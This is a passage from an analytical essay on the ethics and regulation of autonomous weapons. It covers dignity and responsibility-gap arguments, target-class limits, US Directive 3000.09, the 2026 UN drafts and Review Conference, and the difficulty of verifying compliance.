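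*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, appeals to an implicit contract in which soldiers accept that other soldiers may kill them but don't grant machines this permission. Such a contract would explain why killing a soldier with a drone wrongs him while killing him with a shell does not. But it is hard to establish what soldiers have implicitly agreed to, and those who now join an army in a war full of drones may have agreed to more than earlier soldiers did.

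A more basic reply is that the machine doesn't decide anything in the relevant sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to treat a machine as making genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. If the drone only carries out decisions that programmers and commanders have made, they are the ones who show respect or fail to. Sparrow's argument in *Robots and respect* (2016) also depends on whether the robot itself does the killing. With today's drones, it is more natural to say that the commander kills with the drone. We can then ask whether the commander's attack showed enough concern for the people in the search area, as we would ask of someone who orders a bombardment.

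Experiments could not confirm most of the dignity argument. Its supporters need to explain why the lack of human deliberation matters when a drone kills someone but not when an artillery shell does. Their argument also depends on people actually deliberating. Asaro accepts this and writes that someone who approves targets without enough time, training or information may be no better than an automaton. By that standard, 20 seconds is too little time to approve a name.

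Heyns considers the argument from dignity overriding, so no degree of accuracy could make up for the lack of a human decision. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 50 people in an operation and drones would wrongly kill 10. On his view the army must still send the soldiers, even though 40 more innocent people would die. The people at risk would probably prefer the drones. Dignity seems a good reason to keep a human decision when the results are similar, but not when the difference is this large.

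### Four targets

Suppose a commander whose side is justified in fighting sends a drone into an area that civilians have left. The drone has no radio link and chooses its own target. The table applies the arguments to four things the drone might find. The row on the responsibility gap assumes that the drone has the strong kind of autonomy Sparrow describes.

| Argument | Empty tank | Crewed tank | Armed person | Person dropping a weapon | If accuracy improved |
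| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of understanding | Allowed | Forbidden if the crew may be surrendering | Forbidden if the person's status is unclear | Forbidden | Would lapse |
| Responsibility gap | Forbidden if someone might die | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Would remain |
| Dignity | Allowed | Forbidden on Asaro's wording | Forbidden | Forbidden | Would remain |
| Arkin | Allowed | Allowed if the drone errs less than soldiers | Same condition | Same condition | Would get stronger |
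| Strawser | Favoured | Favoured if it spares soldiers | Favoured if it spares soldiers | Little support | Would get stronger |

The responsibility gap argument comes closest to ruling out all autonomous attacks, because a machine with goals of its own might kill someone even if ordered to hit only empty tanks. It rules out very few attacks by the simpler drones that armies have now. The dignity argument rules out only attacks that kill people.

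Attacking an empty tank raises few objections, but a tank that seems empty may have a mechanic asleep inside. Sparrow also warns that robotic tanks may look just like crewed ones. Better sensors could reduce the risk of mistaking an occupied tank for an empty one.

The crewed tank is a difficult case for the dignity argument. Asaro wants a considered human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, including the crew's. Other critics object mainly to weapons that target people as such. ICRAC (2018), for example, would allow narrow exceptions for automatic defence but never the autonomous engagement of "human targets". Yet even if a drone classifies only the tank, the people in it die, and nobody has considered them any more than if they had been on foot. The better reason for treating tanks differently from people on foot is practical, since tanks are easier to recognise and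 their crews can sometimes get out.

The accuracy of a category such as "armed person" depends on where it is used. Sparrow suggests that software could identify soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. This might work well in a trench without civilians, where the remaining objections are dignity and the possibility of surrender. In a village where farmers carry rifles, the software would detect the rifles correctly but mistake the farmers for soldiers.

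A person who drops a weapon may be surrendering or too badly wounded to hold it. He may also be discarding a jammed rifle to draw a pistol, or running away to fight again later. The law protects him in the first two cases but not in the others. A drone would not have to tell these cases apart if its developers programmed it never to attack anyone who has just dropped a weapon. This rule would be stricter than the law. E-International Relations' *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* proposes an even stricter one, which would allow armed drones to attack only to protect someone from an immediate threat.

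Arkin's argument supports a rule against firing on people who aren't holding weapons, since a machine that doesn't need to protect itself can wait. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to drop their rifles when they heard a drone and pick them up after it had gone. The army using the drones would miss some chances to attack, but enemy soldiers who kept putting down their rifles would also shoot less.

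## Rules on human control and on permitted targets

A rule that a drone must never attack someone who has just dropped a weapon limits whom the drone may target. Most national policies instead regulate what people must do before or during an attack. Officials tend to discuss both kinds of rule as human control, but the rules guard against different mistakes.

A rule that requires an operator to approve every target doesn't limit how targeting categories are defined. In the guesthouse case, the operator approved the target and still killed a civilian, because the category "fighter" included anyone who gave fighters lodging. A rule on permitted targets limits the categories themselves. If an army may release autonomous drones only against tanks and warships, its developers can't give those drones a class called "fighter", however careful the operators would be.

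In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It presents these limits as a way for operators to keep control, which is fair because people set them, although each limit works differently.

In the earlier example of the roads behind the front, 1% of the vehicles are military and two thirds of the classifier's flags are wrong. If an army releases 50 one-way drones there and each attacks the first vehicle it flags, about 34 will hit civilian vehicles. A cap of ten drones reduces this to about seven, but each strike is as likely to be wrong as before. If the army confines all 50 drones to the roads nearer the front, where half the vehicles are military, only about one will hit a civilian vehicle. A time limit keeps the commander's information current. If a civilian car turns onto an empty road every ten minutes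 on average, about four will arrive during a forty-minute search and about one during a ten-minute search.

The type of target can matter more than any of these. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles behind the front are trucks of a model that soldiers also drive. If the army adds that model to the target list, the number of civilian vehicles that the software classifies as targets rises from 198 to about 663. The classifier is as accurate as before, because it correctly identifies the model of these civilian trucks.

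### American policy

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, is mainly a rule on human involvement. A weapon's commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a commander who chooses the class of target, the road and the time may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

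The directive includes procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow termination and withstand enemy manipulation, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). But it doesn't put any class of targets off limits. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, autonomous weapons that use physical force need certification, while semi-autonomous ones do not. That gives developers a reason to describe scattered tanks as a single "specific target group" that an operator selected, because the drone would then count as semi-autonomous.

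On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, this requirement excludes a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch. The White House may not have meant this, but the Pentagon will have to decide how to interpret the requirement.

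Gallego doubts that 90 days is enough time to analyse the risks of friendly fire and civilian harm. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, is less concerned. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. This is more reassuring about errors that waste drones or kill American troops than about errors that harm only civilians, which an army has less reason to measure.

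In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at, without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they are a forecast and don't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them.

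Some of the new material could reduce errors. The doctrine envisages AI that compares data about a target from several sources. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might also check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have caught the wrong label on the school at Minab, which had its own website.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another statement, to NOTUS, said that under Directive 3000.09 an operator has always been in the loop. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further intervention. Both statements could be true if the "critical" decision is the decision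 to launch, and if the Pentagon doesn't count older systems such as the Phalanx as AI. But then we still wouldn't know whether a person chooses each target.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what this means, so it would give legal force to a phrase that is already vague. The more concrete provisions would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

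### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to impose a rule. The Pentagon runs Anthropic's AI tools on classified networks and used them in operations against Iran. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". It also held that people should make the final decision to use force. The company and the Pentagon fell out over these positions.

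The June memorandum would leave suppliers little room for such conditions. Contracts must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations writes that this clause is largely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

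Both sides have a reasonable case. A government doesn't want a company to switch off a system in the middle of a war, or to set policy that voters never approved. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and tests could check Amodei's claim about reliability. A supplier's refusal has a limited effect on small drones, because drones like those at Zaporizhzhia can run image recognition on a cheap computer and don't need a large commercial language model.

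### The British and French positions

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, made a similar argument in 2016, when he said that his department would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but might have to reconsider if authoritarian regimes did.

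Competition with an enemy is a serious reason to stop requiring human approval of each target, especially if jamming cuts the link to the operator or missiles arrive too fast for the operator to respond, but it is a much weaker reason to widen the list of permitted targets. Britain could stop requiring an operator's approval for strikes on tanks and still forbid autonomous strikes on people. People who debate only whether to keep a human in the loop tend to miss this option.

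In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British plans over human control and the risk to civilians, and adds that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. If he is right about the records, Britain would struggle to tell whether a looser rule had led to more civilian deaths.

France bans lethal autonomous weapons but permits what it calls partially autonomous ones. A French admiral told AFP, in a story Arab News published as *‘A moral red line’?*, that commanders always exercise "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation. The French policy sounds stricter than the American one, but whether it is depends largely on where France draws the line between partial and full autonomy.

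### The UN drafts of December 2025 and September 2026

The UN experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained rules on both human control and permitted targets. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to achieve it. These included limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

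The first of these would have constrained the category very little, because an army could have complied by limiting its drones to "vehicles". The second was stronger but ambiguous. The ICRC interprets it as limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. But the draft didn't include the words "by nature", so a state could have argued that a civilian van became a military object when soldiers requisitioned it.

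This restriction had disappeared by July 2026. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states in August to restore it, and there is no sign that they did. The table compares the December draft with reports from delegations and Human Rights Watch on the text states adopted in September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
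| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, but excludes attacks on a specific group that the attackers determined |
| Purpose of human judgement and control | Compliance with international law | Compliance with the law of armed conflict |
| Types of targets | Restriction to "military objects" | Apparently no such restriction |
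| Manufacture and transfer | States shall not make or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added in the July draft, then deleted |
| Changes that the system makes to its own mission | No significant changes without human intervention | Missing, according to France |

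Some of these rules were removed to reach consensus, including the paragraph on manufacture. In the session transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He therefore cut the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted this.

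More changes came in the last hours. Human Rights Watch writes that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. For targeting categories, the most important change is the removal of the wording on reliability and predictability. A rule that a drone may attack only armoured carriers does little to protect bus passengers if nobody has to show how often its software mistakes a bus for a carrier.

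The adopted text is still useful because it contains the first description of these weapons that states have agreed on. The chair reads that description as including drones that search for a category of target. The text also requires human judgement and control, though an Italian delegate said people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control. On these readings, a commander who sets the target class, area and time beforehand may meet the requirement.

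### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both resist new binding rules. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the humanitarian harm of attacks. The American delegate was more interested in further talks, and proposed that experts work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

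The case for relying on existing law is that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians or people who have surrendered. If a commander can't use a drone without breaking these rules, using it is illegal today. A new ban might also prohibit some lawful attacks, such as one on a trench that only enemy soldiers occupy.

The ICRC wants two prohibitions and a set of limits. The first prohibition covers autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict. States partly accept it, since the December draft already prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The second covers autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording would ban systems triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow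 only targets that are military by nature.

Besides the risk to soldiers who surrender, the ICRC gives two reasons for the second prohibition that have little to do with battlefields. Police might start to use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them, and a commander can't prevent either development by obeying the law of war.

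Existing law also requires a commander to make a difficult forecast. It sets no acceptable error rate and does not list suitable target classes, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the same drone. A ban on targeting people is cruder but much easier to follow, because an engineer can check whether the software has a class called "person". The ban would rule out some otherwise lawful attacks. That seems justified for weapons that nobody can recall, given how poorly cameras detect surrender, but less clearly so for a supervised gun on an isolated base.

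Restating the law can also achieve less than it seems to. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, judges that the September report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. Turkey went further and stated that even the provisions that use "must" bind each state only to its existing obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the September text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection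 would have been enough to block the proposal.

Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and told reporters, according to Anews, that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. The mandate goes further than the previous one, under which experts only formulated elements that an instrument might contain. But states have not agreed on any binding limit on targets, and the instrument developed over the two years may be voluntary.

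The new instrument may also not cover many of the weapons and systems that cause the errors. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow", because it left out AI that generates targets for people to approve. The agenda would exclude Maven and Lavender, even if officers approved each target in seconds.

Supporters of binding rules could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. In den Bosch mentioned the risk of a breakaway treaty in a March interview with Reuters (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, The Straits Times). South Africa and India have warned against splitting the work between forums, and a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Several European states have recently withdrawn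 from the mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which suggests that even an established weapons ban can lose members when war seems close.

### One drone, three target classes

Suppose again that a commander releases a drone over a stretch of road for forty minutes. It can make one attack, and nobody can call it back. The developers build three versions with the same hardware, training one to target armoured carriers, one to target a common model of pick-up truck, and one to target people. The table shows what each rule would probably mean for each version.

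| Rule | Armoured carrier | Pick-up truck | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Possible after review | Possible after review | Possible after review |
| An operator must approve each target | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| December 2025 UN draft | Allowed if the effects are foreseeable | Depends on what "military objects" means | Seems to be excluded |
| September 2026 UN text | Allowed if existing law allows it | Same condition | Same condition |
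| ICRC proposal | Allowed if the effects are predictable | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The directive and the approval rule treat all three drones alike, because neither depends on the class. In practice, Pentagon reviewers would probably be much more reluctant to certify the third drone than the first, but that reluctance would come from their own judgement and the law of war.

The September text also has the same entry for all three cases, though existing law would often lead to different answers. An attack on carriers may be lawful on a road that only the army uses. An attack on pick-ups is lawful only if the commander has strong grounds to think every matching truck on that road will be a military objective. The drone that attacks people would also have to spare anyone wounded or surrendering.

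Only the ICRC's proposal clearly separates the carrier from the other two classes. Developers would also find it hard to evade its wording by renaming the class. If they trained the drone on rifles and claimed that a rifle is a military object, the profile would still represent the person carrying it.

However, the proposal would not stop the drone from hitting a carrier that serves as an ambulance. It also limits only what a commander may use the weapon against, while the software decides what the weapon hits. A commander whose drone mistakes 2% of buses for carriers would still formally comply. The limit needs a second rule requiring armies to test the profile on local civilian traffic and keep the drone off any road where too many of its matches would be wrong.

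### Why compliance is hard to verify

Satellites can count warships and missile silos, but their images can't show whether a drone attacks only carriers or also people, because both versions may have the same camera, computer and warhead and differ in a single file. The DevDroid guns in Ukraine already detect and track people, and the company has left automatic firing switched off. Even if an inspector confirmed that setting, it could be changed the next day.

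Reading the software would help only partly. Inspectors could look for a class called "person", but they usually can't work out from a classifier's parameters what else it will match. To find out, they would need to fly the drone over staged traffic and dummies, and the army could load a different file afterwards. States are also reluctant to show their software to anyone. Before the September text was final, Turkey said that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

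Evidence after a strike is patchy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in an attack. Ukrainian specialists could examine the code at Zaporizhzhia because the module was unencrypted, but an army that wanted to hide a forbidden target class would encrypt the module. A rule that operators must approve each target is even harder to check from wreckage. Finding an antenna doesn't show that anyone approved the target, though a missing one suggests that nobody could have done so in flight.

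Some limits on a drone are visible in its hardware. A small battery restricts how long it can search, and a warhead designed to pierce armour is weak evidence that its makers intended it for use against vehicles. States could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved version of the software with an outside body. Anyone who recovered a drone could then check whether it was running an approved version without seeing the training data, but only if they could read the drone's memory.

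Checks within a state are much easier. Armies can log the class, area and time a commander set, along with the software version and the pictures that led to each attack. The incident reports in the Senate bill would give Congress some of this information. The voluntary exchanges the United States proposed would give other states less, since each government would choose what to disclose.

A rule that outsiders can't fully verify can still be worth having, because armies that intend to comply need to know what to order from manufacturers and what to teach commanders. The convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. The harder problem is the fear that an enemy will cheat, which already drives the British debate. A country with that fear can accept a limit on targets more easily than a requirement to approve every strike. An army that gives up autonomous attacks on people can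 still send autonomous drones against the enemy's tanks when jamming cuts the link, whereas an army that must approve every target would have to ground them.
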